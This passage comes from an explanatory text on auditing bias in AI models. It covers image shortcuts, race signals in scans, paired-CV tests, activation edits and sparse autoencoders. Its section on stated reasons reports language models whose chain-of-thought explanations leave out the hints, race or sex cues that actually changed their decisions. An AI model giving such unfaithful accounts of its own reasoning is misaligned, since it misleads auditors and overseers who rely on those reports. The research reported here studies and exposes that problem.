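3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards dark skin, is the concept vector v.
4. For each image of a malignant mole, calculate how fast the "malignant" score rises as the activations move in that direction.

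The last step uses

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

where a(x) is the list of activations and h is the part of the model that turns them into the score. If the gradient is (2, −1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), S is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. The TCAV score is the share of images for which S is positive, so if 80 of 100 are, the score is 0.8. The auditor repeats the procedure with randomly chosen images in place of the concept and disregards any score that random sets could produce.

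TCAV measures how often the model's output would rise, not by how much, so a TCAV score of 0.8 can come from a negligible effect. The concept vector also depends on the example images. If most of the dark-skin photographs came from one clinic, it may partly represent that clinic's camera. Skin-tone labels are doubtful too. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* (2026) notes that the Fitzpatrick skin type was not designed as a general scale of skin tone, and that researchers have questioned its validity and repeatability for fairness tests. Sensitivity to skin tone also doesn't prove bias, because a model may need to account for it to assess a mole correctly, so the auditor still has to compare error rates.

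### From a highlighted region to a tested cue

Explanations of all these kinds suggest hypotheses, which the investigator then has to test:

1. Inspect explanations for many images.
2. Form a specific hypothesis, such as "the letter in the corner raises the predicted risk".
3. Remove the cue from images that have it, insert it into images that don't, and compare the effect with edits of the same size elsewhere.
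4. Measure the model's performance on data from another source, where the cue and the label may no longer go together.

This procedure can only confirm a cue that somebody has noticed. Controlled tests are needed to find out whether heat maps reveal shortcuts that nobody suspects.

A well-known example comes from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when several groups reported models that accurately detected the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt and examined such models in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal version 2021). Like the earlier groups, they took positive and negative images from different places. The 408 positive X-rays came from an online collection that drew on figures in scientific papers and other web sources, and the negative ones from a collection of 112,120 X-rays from a single US hospital. Any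 consistent difference between the two collections therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

The models did well on held-out images from these collections but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Models trained on the Spanish images also did much worse on the original images, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region. The same problem appeared with simpler models, and when images counted as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in them.

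Heat maps made with expected gradients sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters marking the patient's left or right side, arrows and other annotations, the image edges, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. To look for further differences, DeGrave and colleagues trained a second kind of network to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones, and the reverse. It changed the density of the lungs, which is a real sign of disease, but it also added or removed side markers and altered the image borders.

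They then edited the X-rays by hand. In one pair, they swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative image. The predicted log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image and rose by 13.85 for the negative one, multiplying the negative image's odds by about a million. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these swaps lowered the positive image's score as much, and only four raised the negative image's score as much. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, multiplied that image's predicted odds by about 700. These edits reveal more than the heat maps because the shoulder test identifies position as the property that mattered.

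DeGrave and colleagues warn that an outside test can also miss a shortcut. The patients' positions differed in similar ways in both datasets, so a model that used position would keep some of its accuracy in Spain. They conclude that only a minority of the models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19.

### What researchers have found since

These findings concern models from the early months of the pandemic, which were trained on unusually poor data. Later work suggests that better data collection removes some of the shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) built detectors for particular image properties and tested whether they could separate positive from negative cases in four COVID-19 datasets. The detectors for sharpness and contrast could do so in COVIDx, an early public dataset that computer scientists assembled, but not in three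 datasets that medical professionals curated. Those three datasets may still contain other shortcuts, such as text markers.

*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) cites a review that found a lack of clinically viable COVID-19 imaging models a year into the pandemic, and names shortcut learning as a major reason. Models outside COVID-19 research also often lose accuracy at new sites. According to *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026), a review of 86 radiology algorithms found that 81% did worse on outside data, and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.1 in AUC. Shortcuts are one possible cause, but scanners and patients also differ between hospitals.

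### Shortcuts in models trained without labels

Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large model that has already learned to represent images, usually without labels for any particular task. They add a small classifier on top, so one flaw in the foundation model can affect many products. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for such flaws.

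A foundation model does not output a diagnosis to explain, so Kauffmann and colleagues explained why it represents two images as similar. They used BiLRP, which divides the similarity score among pairs of regions, one from each image. PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, represented two COVID-positive X-rays as similar largely because both contained text-like annotations. CLIP is a general model that learns by matching images with captions, and BIFOLD's *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models* reports that PubMedCLIP inherited its reliance on text from CLIP.

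The researchers then tested classifiers built on several foundation models, along with an ordinary network trained on labelled images:

| Model and task | Accuracy on ordinary test set | Accuracy on harder test set |
|---|---|---|
| PubMedCLIP, COVID-19 | 88.6% | 75.2% (images from the online collection only) |
| CLIP, types of truck | 85.0% | 80.5% (the same logo added to every image) |
| Labelled training, types of truck | 83.8% | 83.2% (the same logo added to every image) |
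| SimCLR, types of fish | 82.2% | 78.6% (only images with people) |
| Barlow Twins, types of fish | 83.1% | 75.6% (only images with people) |
| Labelled training, types of fish | 86.2% | 84.2% (only images with people) |

The COVID-19 classifier wrongly flagged ten of the 25 COVID-negative images (40%) from the online collection, which DeGrave and colleagues had also used, and none of those from the US hospital. With so few images, the 40% is a rough figure. The truck result is clearer. Many garbage trucks in the data carried a logo in the lower left corner, and after the researchers added a similar logo to every picture, 55% of the CLIP classifier's errors were pictures it mislabeled as "garbage truck".

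The fish result is convincing only for Barlow Twins, whose accuracy was 81.1% on images without people. SimCLR's was 78.4%, almost the same as on images with people. Its apparent loss may therefore come from how the researchers reweighted the classes.

Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these shortcuts more to the learning methods than to the data. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match different crops of the same photograph, and a person in the centre is often enough to match them. Text and faces help CLIP match images with captions. This explanation is plausible, but CLIP was trained on different images from the other models, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the learning method.

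Their study of factory inspection comes closer to identifying the property a model uses. A simple detector flagged a product as defective if its photograph differed too much from photographs of good products. Ordinary heat maps attributed the detector's decisions mostly to the defect and partly to the background. The researchers then divided these contributions by frequency, which separates fine detail from broad shapes, and found that the background's contribution came mainly from fine detail. To test whether the detector relied on this detail, they resized the photographs with a better method that smooths it. The share of defects that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%.

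Both problems could be reduced without retraining the foundation model. Removing the five internal feature maps that responded most to text restored CLIP's accuracy on trucks with logos to 85.0%, though removing 20 lowered it to 81.2%. Blurring the detector's input photographs of the factory raised its F1 score from 0.80 back to 0.93. Kauffmann and colleagues describe their study as the first to show such effects in unsupervised learning, but *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already demonstrated them in detectors of this kind.

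### The outline of the brain

A cue can also come from the software that prepares the images. Skull-stripping software removes everything but the brain from an MRI scan. Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, studied its effect in data from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, a widely used collection. They took 990 scans from 159 patients and 990 from 201 healthy people of similar age and sex, and kept all of each person's scans in the same part of the data. They trained the same network on the full scans and on versions reduced to pure black and white, which removes the texture of the brain tissue but keeps shapes:

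| Version of the scan | Accuracy with skull | Accuracy without skull |
|---|---|---|
| Full grey scale | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| Black and white, low threshold | about 63% | 78.1% |
| Black and white, middle threshold | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| Black and white, high threshold | 78.0% | 81.6% |

Once the skull was gone, removing the texture made little difference. LRP heat maps for these models were concentrated at the edge of the brain. Tinauer and colleagues conclude that skull-stripping creates an artificial outline, which the network uses as a shortcut.

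The experiment supports the claim that texture matters little, but whether the outline is a shortcut is more debatable. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, so the outline contains real evidence of disease. The software also processed scans of patients and healthy people in the same way, whereas the annotations in the COVID-19 collections depended on the source. The outline can therefore help the model only if the brains differ or the software makes different errors on them. A heat map cannot distinguish these explanations because it would highlight the same edge in either case. One test would be to strip the same scans with different software and see whether the predictions change. Another would be to alter the edge slightly without changing the brain's volume.

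### Race in medical images

Some information is spread so widely through an image that heat maps do not show where it is. In *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans, which radiologists cannot do. On chest X-rays, the AUC for identifying Black patients was 0.97 to 0.99, and it was still 0.96 to 0.98 on images from another hospital. The version published in 2022, *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, also reports high performance.

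The researchers could not find the source of the signal. Body mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and disease labels alone gave at most 0.61. Heat maps did not single out any part of the body, and the AUC stayed above 0.86 after the researchers covered the regions the maps highlighted. Networks trained on one ninth of the image reached an AUC of up to 0.88. Networks also did well on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

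Banerjee and colleagues took a network trained only to detect disease, froze its internal features and trained a new final layer to predict race from them. The AUC was 0.80 to 0.86, depending on the racial group. The features therefore contained information about race, but this does not show that the network used it to detect disease.

Other studies have found that diagnostic errors are more common in some patient groups than in others. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021) examines underdiagnosis, or wrongly reporting that a patient is healthy. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026) reports that chest X-ray classifiers have missed disease more often in Black and Hispanic patients and in those of lower socioeconomic status. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) found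 that, across five datasets, a leading foundation model missed disease more often in Black, female and younger patients. The model's gaps were larger than those of board-certified radiologists, and its features contained substantial information about race.

If a model encodes demographic information and also performs worse for some groups, that suggests a link but does not prove that the encoding causes the gap. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) provide stronger evidence in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They found that models used demographic shortcuts, and that correcting these narrowed the gaps on data similar to the training set but not reliably at new sites. Models that encoded less demographic information were often fairer at new sites.

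The newest results make the link look weaker, at least for one common type of system. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, studied 230,697 X-rays from 60,518 patients at a Boston hospital. They kept each foundation model fixed and trained a linear classifier on its features to detect ten findings, such as fluid around the lungs. Then they subtracted the part of the features that race could predict linearly, retrained the classifier and measured the change:

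| Measure, averaged over models and findings | AUC |
|---|---|
| Predicting race (Black or white) from the features | 0.83 |
| Loss in detecting findings after removing race | 0.0015 |
| Loss in detecting findings after removing heart failure | 0.018 |
| Gap between the best and worst of four racial groups, before removing race | 0.071 |
| The same gap after removing race | 0.070 |

The features contained a lot of information about race, but the classifiers hardly needed the linear part of that information, and removing it barely changed the gap. Kim and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to differences in how common the findings are in each group. Their evidence is thin, since the correlation between a group's AUC and the finding's prevalence in that group was only −0.2. Chance also inflates a gap between the best and worst of four groups, especially when some groups are small.

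Their result does not rule out bias in systems that use race in more complicated ways. After the subtraction, a small neural network could still predict race from the features with an AUC of 0.91, and if a hospital retrains the whole model, the model might use that information. AUC also measures only how well a model ranks patients within a group, while underdiagnosis depends on the cut-off for reporting disease. At the cut-offs Kim and colleagues chose, false positive rates differed by 14 to 17 percentage points between groups defined by age or race, much more than the AUC gaps would suggest.

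## Finding bias in language models

A large language model generates text one word or word fragment at a time. An employer can screen applicants by giving the model a CV and asking for a yes or no. The input is free text, so an auditor cannot look for a suspicious column, such as the lender's district flag.

An auditor can look for an explanation of a language model's decision in its input, its stated reasons, or its internal features. Changing the input text and checking whether the decision changes requires only the ability to run the model. The model's stated reasons are even easier to obtain, but they are also model output and may not describe how it reached the decision. Features inside the network can reveal more about the mechanism, but examining them requires access that few outside auditors of commercial models have.

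### Changing only the name

The paired-CV test comes from research on human employers. *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (Gillani and Baig, 2026) reports that in a 2004 experiment, invented CVs with names such as Emily or Greg received 50% more callbacks than otherwise identical CVs with names such as Lakisha or Jamal.

Suppose an auditor makes two copies of each of 400 CVs. Version A has a name common among white Americans, version B has one common among Black Americans, and everything else is the same. The model decides whom to interview:

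| | B: interview | B: reject |
|---|---|---|
| A: interview | 180 | 22 |
| A: reject | 8 | 190 |

The interview rates are 50.5% for A (202 of 400) and 47% for B (188 of 400), a gap of 3.5 points. Only the 30 pairs with different decisions provide evidence about the name. If the name had no effect, each of these pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 22 to 8 would occur about 1.6% of the time (exact McNemar's test).

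Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same CV can get different answers on different runs. A simple count of changed decisions includes these random changes, while McNemar's test allows for them because they should fall evenly in both directions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) added demographic details to clinical questions and found that 1,097 of 5,400 answers (20.3%) changed. To interpret that figure, an auditor needs to know how many answers would have changed if the questions had been rerun unchanged. The paper points out that demographic details are sometimes medically relevant, so a changed answer is not necessarily unfair.

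*Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) made this comparison for two recent OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. Demographic cues had no statistically significant effect on the scores or ranks of CVs, and they changed the shortlist no more than rerunning the model did. According to the paper, these results do not prove that the models are unbiased, because unstable answers can hide a small bias.

Comparing more than two groups can also make noise look like bias, because the difference between the highest and lowest of six scores is larger by chance than the difference between two. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *AgentFairBench* that it is 2.25 times as large on average if the noise is normally distributed. In an earlier draft, they compared the spread across six groups with the difference between two runs and took the resulting ratio of about 2.4 for a substantial disparity.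 Dividing by 2.25 reduces that ratio to just 1.07. Their corrected study of four models still found a small, consistent effect in some hiring tests, where names associated with white men received the lowest scores.

### What a name signals

A name can signal more than race or sex. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) adds regional origin and when a family immigrated, and *Understanding Intrinsic Socioeconomic Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) adds religion, nationality and age. When Morla and colleagues checked what the names in their test conveyed, they found that perceived social class varied with the intended race. If a model treats Emily and Lakisha differently, it may therefore be responding partly to class. An auditor can test for this by using many names for each group and comparing names of the same race that suggest different classes.

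*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research in which demographic identity could be detected from the prose of CVs even after names and other identifying details had been removed.

Other signals of the same group can lead to a different verdict. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, asked three models for medical, salary and legal advice in 14.8 million prompts. They signalled the user's race through a first name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit label. They then measured how each cue changed the answers across prompts, and correlated these changes:

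| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Same race, different types of cue | 0.66 |
| Black and white users, same type of cue | 0.98 |

The type of cue affected the pattern of answers more than the race the cue signalled. Correlations don't reflect uniform differences between groups, so Tonneau and colleagues also compared average outcomes. Names and earlier conversations usually produced little or no racial gap, while dialect and explicit labels often produced a gap. For legal advice from GPT-5.2, even the direction of the gap depended on the cue.

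Changing the dialect of a question is a less controlled test than changing a name, because it alters the wording of the whole question. But an audit that changed only names could miss a disadvantage that depends on how users write.

### Adding realistic details

The rest of the prompt also affects the results, so a study's design must account for how realistic its prompts are. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real CVs from information technology with names that signalled race and sex. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate. When the prompt described the task simply, the models showed little or no bias.

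The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details from Meta, the racial gap in interview rates for the open model Mistral Small rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. When the commercial models had to write out their reasoning first, the gap disappeared, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The largest gaps in the study were about 12 points when averaged over the four instructions, and up to 15 points for some combinations of model, details and instruction.

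All of these gaps favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language in Meta's description caused the gaps, but removing it made little difference. They did not find out why the added details had this effect. Their prompts lacked detailed job descriptions, so the gaps might change again in a real hiring system. An auditor should test the prompt the employer actually uses.

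### Early evidence on stated reasons

Many models write out reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested whether this text revealed what had influenced the answer. They planted misleading cues in multiple-choice questions given to GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one test, they reordered the options in worked examples so that the correct answer always had the same letter.

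*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that when the answer to every example question in a prompt had the same letter, language models often picked that letter on new questions too. Their reasoning justified the choice without mentioning the pattern. When such cues pointed to wrong answers, accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks.

Turpin and colleagues also used ambiguous questions about two people from different social groups. They added weak evidence that could make either person a slightly more plausible answer. The models could cite this evidence to justify their answers, and the researchers found that these explanations could mask social bias.

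*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example with two candidates for a nursing job. GPT-3.5 chose the second candidate, a woman, in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' sexes, it chose the second candidate, now a man, 30% of the time. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills, but never sex.

Matton and colleagues turned this comparison into a general measure. For each fact in a question, they estimate how much changing it alters the model's answers and how often the model's explanations cite it, then correlate the two. On 30 of Turpin and colleagues' social-bias questions, the correlation was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.56 for GPT-4o and 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with wide margins of error.

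An influence that a model omits from its explanations may reflect a safeguard against stereotypes rather than prejudice. In one example, the researchers asked GPT-4o whether a rich man or a low-income man was incompetent, when one was asking for help and the other was checking an oven. GPT-4o almost always answered that this was undetermined, and its explanations cited the ambiguity. But when the researchers removed the descriptions of the men's wealth, it frequently picked the man asking for help. The mention of wealth had apparently triggered the safeguard, but the explanations didn't include this.

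### Newer reasoning models

Developers now train reasoning models to work through problems at length before answering. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that these models were significantly more likely than ordinary models to mention the cues that influenced them. The rates vary widely between studies. Barez and colleagues report tests in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a planted hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In *Lie to Me* (2026), the rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, and 12 open models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. The paper attributes the difference in DeepSeek-R1's rates to hint design, model version and the criteria for counting an acknowledgement.

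An auditor who sees only the models' final answers will miss most acknowledgements of hints. By a keyword count, these appeared in about 87.5% of the models' working but only 28.6% of their final answers.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that hint tests are too strict because any explanation has to leave something out, so reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. Barez and colleagues agree that an explanation need not include every step, but they require it to include the causes that mattered. Their standard is better for a bias audit, because if changing an applicant's race reverses the decision, the auditor needs an explanation that mentions race.

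In Karvonen and Marks's hiring study, a model's stated reasons did not reveal its bias. In one scenario, Claude 4 Sonnet with reasoning mode on had interview rates 10 to 11 percentage points higher for Black and female candidates. Its decision changed with the demographic signal for 63 CVs, and its reasoning did not acknowledge race or sex as a factor for any of them.

### Searching for factors that go unmentioned

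Those tests begin with a bias that somebody suspects. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for others:

1. A language model reads 30 sample applications and proposes factors that might affect the decision.
2. For each factor, it writes two versions of many applications, one that strengthens the factor and one that removes or reverses it.
3. The model under investigation decides both versions. McNemar's test, corrected for the number of factors, checks whether the decisions differ.
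4. Another model reads the reasoning in the pairs with different decisions. The search drops any factor that the reasoning cites in more than 30% of them.

The researchers applied this method to seven models from 2025 and three tasks: hiring, lending and university admissions. They found unmentioned effects of 1.5 to 6 percentage points. In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women. The search also found factors that an audit of protected attributes would have missed, such as formal writing in loan applications, which two Gemma models favoured.

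Claude Sonnet 4's loan approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher for applicants from minority religions than for others. In one pair of applications that differed only in a sentence about religion, the model's reasoning treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version but said creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio in the other. The reasoning mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

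Reasoning training did not appear to reduce the number of unmentioned biases. On loans, the reasoning model QwQ-32B had as many as an ordinary model from the same family.

The method found 34 of 40 biases that the researchers had secretly planted. But a third of the effects it reported had 95% confidence intervals that included zero, and some of the reported effects may not hold up on new data. Rewriting an application can also change more than the intended factor. The researchers discarded 42% of the candidate factors for this reason, and acknowledge that some flawed factors probably remained.

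A model may still be biased even if the search finds nothing, because the search drops biases that the model mentions in its reasoning. Even a statement that a factor is irrelevant counts as a mention. Grok 4.1 Fast had few unmentioned biases partly because it often brought up demographics in its reasoning. For one race-related factor, it did so in 67.5% of ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1.

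An explanation can be too short to reveal every influence on a model's decision. Gillani and Baig had seven models, most of them small, choose between invented doctors and give a reason in one or two sentences. Female names raised a doctor's chance of selection by 2.5 percentage points, and names associated with minorities generally raised it by 1 to 3 points. At most 0.03% of the reasons mentioned sex or ethnicity. A better patient rating raised the chance by 31 points, so a short reason that cites only the rating gives the main cause correctly but omits the effect of the name.

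A model's stated reasons are more useful when they make a claim that an auditor can test. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own decision would change, then checked whether it did. Larger models succeeded more often. Prompting the models to build the edit around a rationale made the edits smaller and more like human explanations but less likely to change the decision, so a more convincing explanation was not necessarily more accurate.

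### Probes and directions inside the network

As a language model processes a CV, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or word fragment. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from these activations, h. For example, a probe for the applicant's gender might calculate w · h + c, using weights w and a constant c learned when the probe is trained, and predict "female" if the result is positive. As with race in X-rays, a probe that predicts gender accurately does not prove that the model uses gender in its decision.

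To test whether information in a model's activations affects its decisions, a researcher can change the activations and rerun the model. Researchers often start by finding a direction, for instance by subtracting the average activations for one group of texts from the average for another. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) did this with statements by experts and by novices. Adding this direction to the activations of a small Gemma model raised its hiring rate from 49.6% to 74.6%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 24.8%. The direction therefore affected hiring decisions, which a probe alone could not have established.

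Karvonen and Marks found directions for race and sex in a separate set of invented scenarios, then neutralised them while the models read the CVs. For one direction, the edit is

h′ = h − (h · u − m) u

where u is the direction, scaled to length 1, and m is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along it. Suppose that u is (0.6, 0.8), the groups average 1 and 7, and a CV has activations of (2, 6). Its position is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 6 = 6, and the midpoint is 4. The edit subtracts 2u, which gives (0.8, 4.4). The new position is 4, and everything at right angles to u stays the same. After the edit, every CV has the same position along u, whatever the name on it.

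They applied this edit at every layer of four open models. The gaps in interview rates typically fell below 1 percentage point and always stayed below 2.5, even with the realistic details that had made the written instructions ineffective. The edit also reduced a gap that came from college affiliations instead of names. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

The CVs and prompts had not changed, so this is strong evidence that the gaps depended on information along these directions. It is weaker evidence that the information was only about race or sex, because if names signal class as well as race, a direction derived from names may carry both. Neutralising random directions in the same way would be a useful control for the general disruption an edit causes.

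A model's activations can also differ by race when its decisions do not. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) created 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in a name associated with Black or white Americans. A Gemma 3 model showed no racial gap in approvals, but its activations differed between the two versions. Adding the average difference to the activations at certain layers reversed nearly all of the decisions. The effect was much stronger in one direction than the other, and in a Qwen model the opposite direction was stronger.

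They conclude that auditing outputs is not enough. But they multiplied the average difference by 5 to 40 before adding it, so the result mainly shows what an exaggerated signal could do, not that race affected the original decisions. They provide more practical evidence of risk with prompts that introduced bias against applicants with Black-associated names without explicitly asking for it.

### Sparse autoencoders and the biographies experiment

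Finding a direction for race requires someone to suspect race first. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations into many features without such a starting point:

h = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + e

Each feature has a fixed direction vᵢ, and fᵢ measures how strongly the feature is active. Training keeps most of the fᵢ at zero for any given text, which makes the features easier to interpret. The term b is a constant, and e is what the features do not reproduce. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

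To test whether a feature affects an output m, they set it to zero and calculate

Effectᵢ = m(with fᵢ = 0) − m(original)

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used this idea to remove gender bias from a classifier that predicted people's occupations from their biographies. They built the classifier on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and trained it only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label as well as occupation did. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

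Testing every feature one by one would be slow, so the researchers estimated the effects with a version of integrated gradients. They found 67 features that mattered to the classifier, read the texts associated with each and judged 55 irrelevant to occupation, many because they concerned gender. Then they set those 55 to zero:

| Classifier | Correct occupation | Output matches gender | Correct occupation in the worst group |
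|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features suppressed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Suppressed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

On the balanced test set, an output unrelated to gender would match gender 50% of the time. The original classifier mostly predicted gender, and suppressing the features removed nearly all of its dependence on gender. After retraining on the same biased data, the classifier did about as well as one trained on balanced data. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the experiment with a different method for finding important features and got similar results.

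The experiment is a favourable case for the method, with two occupations, an obvious shortcut and a tiny model. The method also depends on a person recognising that a feature is irrelevant, which is easy for words associated with women but would be harder for a subtle proxy such as a district.

### Incomplete and mislabelled features

Sparse autoencoders do not capture all the variation in a model's activations. In Marks and colleagues' experiments, the leftover term e accounted for 1% to 15% of that variation, and it could contain a bias. Tripathy and Buckmann could measure the racial difference in their mortgage model and use it to change decisions, but they could not trace it to specific features. A model may therefore be biased even if a search finds no feature for race.

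Marks and colleagues treat the leftover term as another part of the network and measure its effect too. If the effect is large, the auditor at least knows that the features do not fully explain the decision. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) trained autoencoders on narrower subjects and recovered some features that a general one had missed, including in the biographies task.

Bias may also be spread over many features. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) suppressed features one at a time and found that no single suppression reduced the likelihood of stereotyped sentences by more than 2.38%, and around half made them more likely. This is a good reason to test groups of features or whole directions, as the biographies and hiring experiments did.

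Feature labels can also be wrong. A feature that is active in biographies of women might represent something else common in those texts. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) therefore separates features that appear alongside a demographic label from features that affect the model's demographic predictions, and compares the effects of suppressing each set.

In the biographies experiment, choosing features by human judgement worked as well as choosing them with the true gender labels. For comparison, Marks and colleagues used the labels to find the 55 features with the largest measured effect on how well the output matched gender. When they suppressed those features, occupation accuracy was again 88.5%.

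Reading features without changing them has been less successful. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent a record of another model's unexpected behaviour and asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would change it. The agent could use sparse autoencoders or either of two tools that describe activations in words. None of the three improved its predictions, although all had helped in earlier tests on models with implanted quirks. The tools often identified both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely showed that one caused the other. An auditor who can run the model can make the edit and observe the result instead of predicting it.

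## Tracing a bias to the training data or to a human choice

Suppose an auditor has established that the district flag lowers Group 2's scores. A manager may have chosen the flag's weight of −20 in the formula, or training may have produced it from the records of earlier loans. Those records may be accurate, or they may leave out most of the flagged borrowers who repaid. The refused applicant's attribution for district is −13 in every case, because an attribution describes only the finished formula. To find the origin of the weight, the auditor has to change one step in how the model was made, rebuild it and see whether the gap changes.

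### Seven places where a bias can enter

*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) sorts the sources of harm by the stage of development at which they arise. The table applies the same idea to the lender, starting with the earliest stage:

| Source | Example | What explanations would show | Experiment to confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| History recorded in the data | Earlier lenders charged flagged districts more interest, so more borrowers there defaulted | A large contribution from an input that reflects past treatment | Retrain on borrowers who paid the same rate |
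| People missing from the data | The records include few flagged borrowers who repaid | A handful of training records determine the weight on district | Add or reweight records of the missing people and retrain |
| The label | The lender predicts late payment instead of default | Large contributions from inputs that predict the label but not the real goal | Keep the data and inputs, change the label and retrain |
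| The inputs | The lender includes the district flag | The flag accounts for much of the gap | Retrain without the flag and check whether other inputs replace it |
| The objective | Training rewards average accuracy, so errors on a small group count for little | Models trained on each group separately weigh the inputs differently | Give both groups' errors equal weight and retrain |
| The decision threshold | The lender approves scores of 40 or more | Explanations of decisions change with the cut-off, but explanations of scores do not | Apply other cut-offs to the same scores |
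| The manner of use | Staff overrule refusals more often for Group 1 | Nothing unusual, because the model is the same | Compare final decisions with the model's, and have staff decide the same cases with and without the score |

The threshold is the easiest source of bias to test because changing it requires no retraining. In the earlier example of ten people from each group who would repay, the lender approved 80% of Group 1 and 40% of Group 2. Everyone it refused scored 30. If the lender lowered the cut-off to 30, it would approve everyone in the example and close the gap without changing the formula, but it might also approve more people who default.

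Retraining experiments need repetition because two models trained on the same data can differ. Training usually involves randomness, for instance in the order of the records. *f-INE* (2025) therefore treats the influence of training data as a hypothesis to test against this randomness. An auditor can do the same by retraining several times with and without the change and comparing the two sets of gaps. Two sources of bias can also mask each other, so if zip code carries the same information as the district flag, removing only one of them may change little.

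### A health algorithm that predicted cost

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) traced the bias in a commercial algorithm to its label. US health systems use such algorithms to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments to people with complex needs. By industry estimates, they apply them to about 200 million people a year. Outside researchers rarely see how a commercial algorithm works, but this team had the algorithm's inputs, scores and label, as well as the patients' later health records.

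The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm calculated each patient's score from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

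At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

The bias arose because the algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost, and the hospital treated this as a measure of need. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year. Obermeyer and colleagues cite research on three possible causes: barriers to care that affect poor patients even when they have insurance, Black patients' distrust of the health system, and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. Their own data do not separate these causes.

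### Why an explanation of the cost model would look reasonable

Most routine checks would have cleared the algorithm:

| Check | Black patients | White patients |
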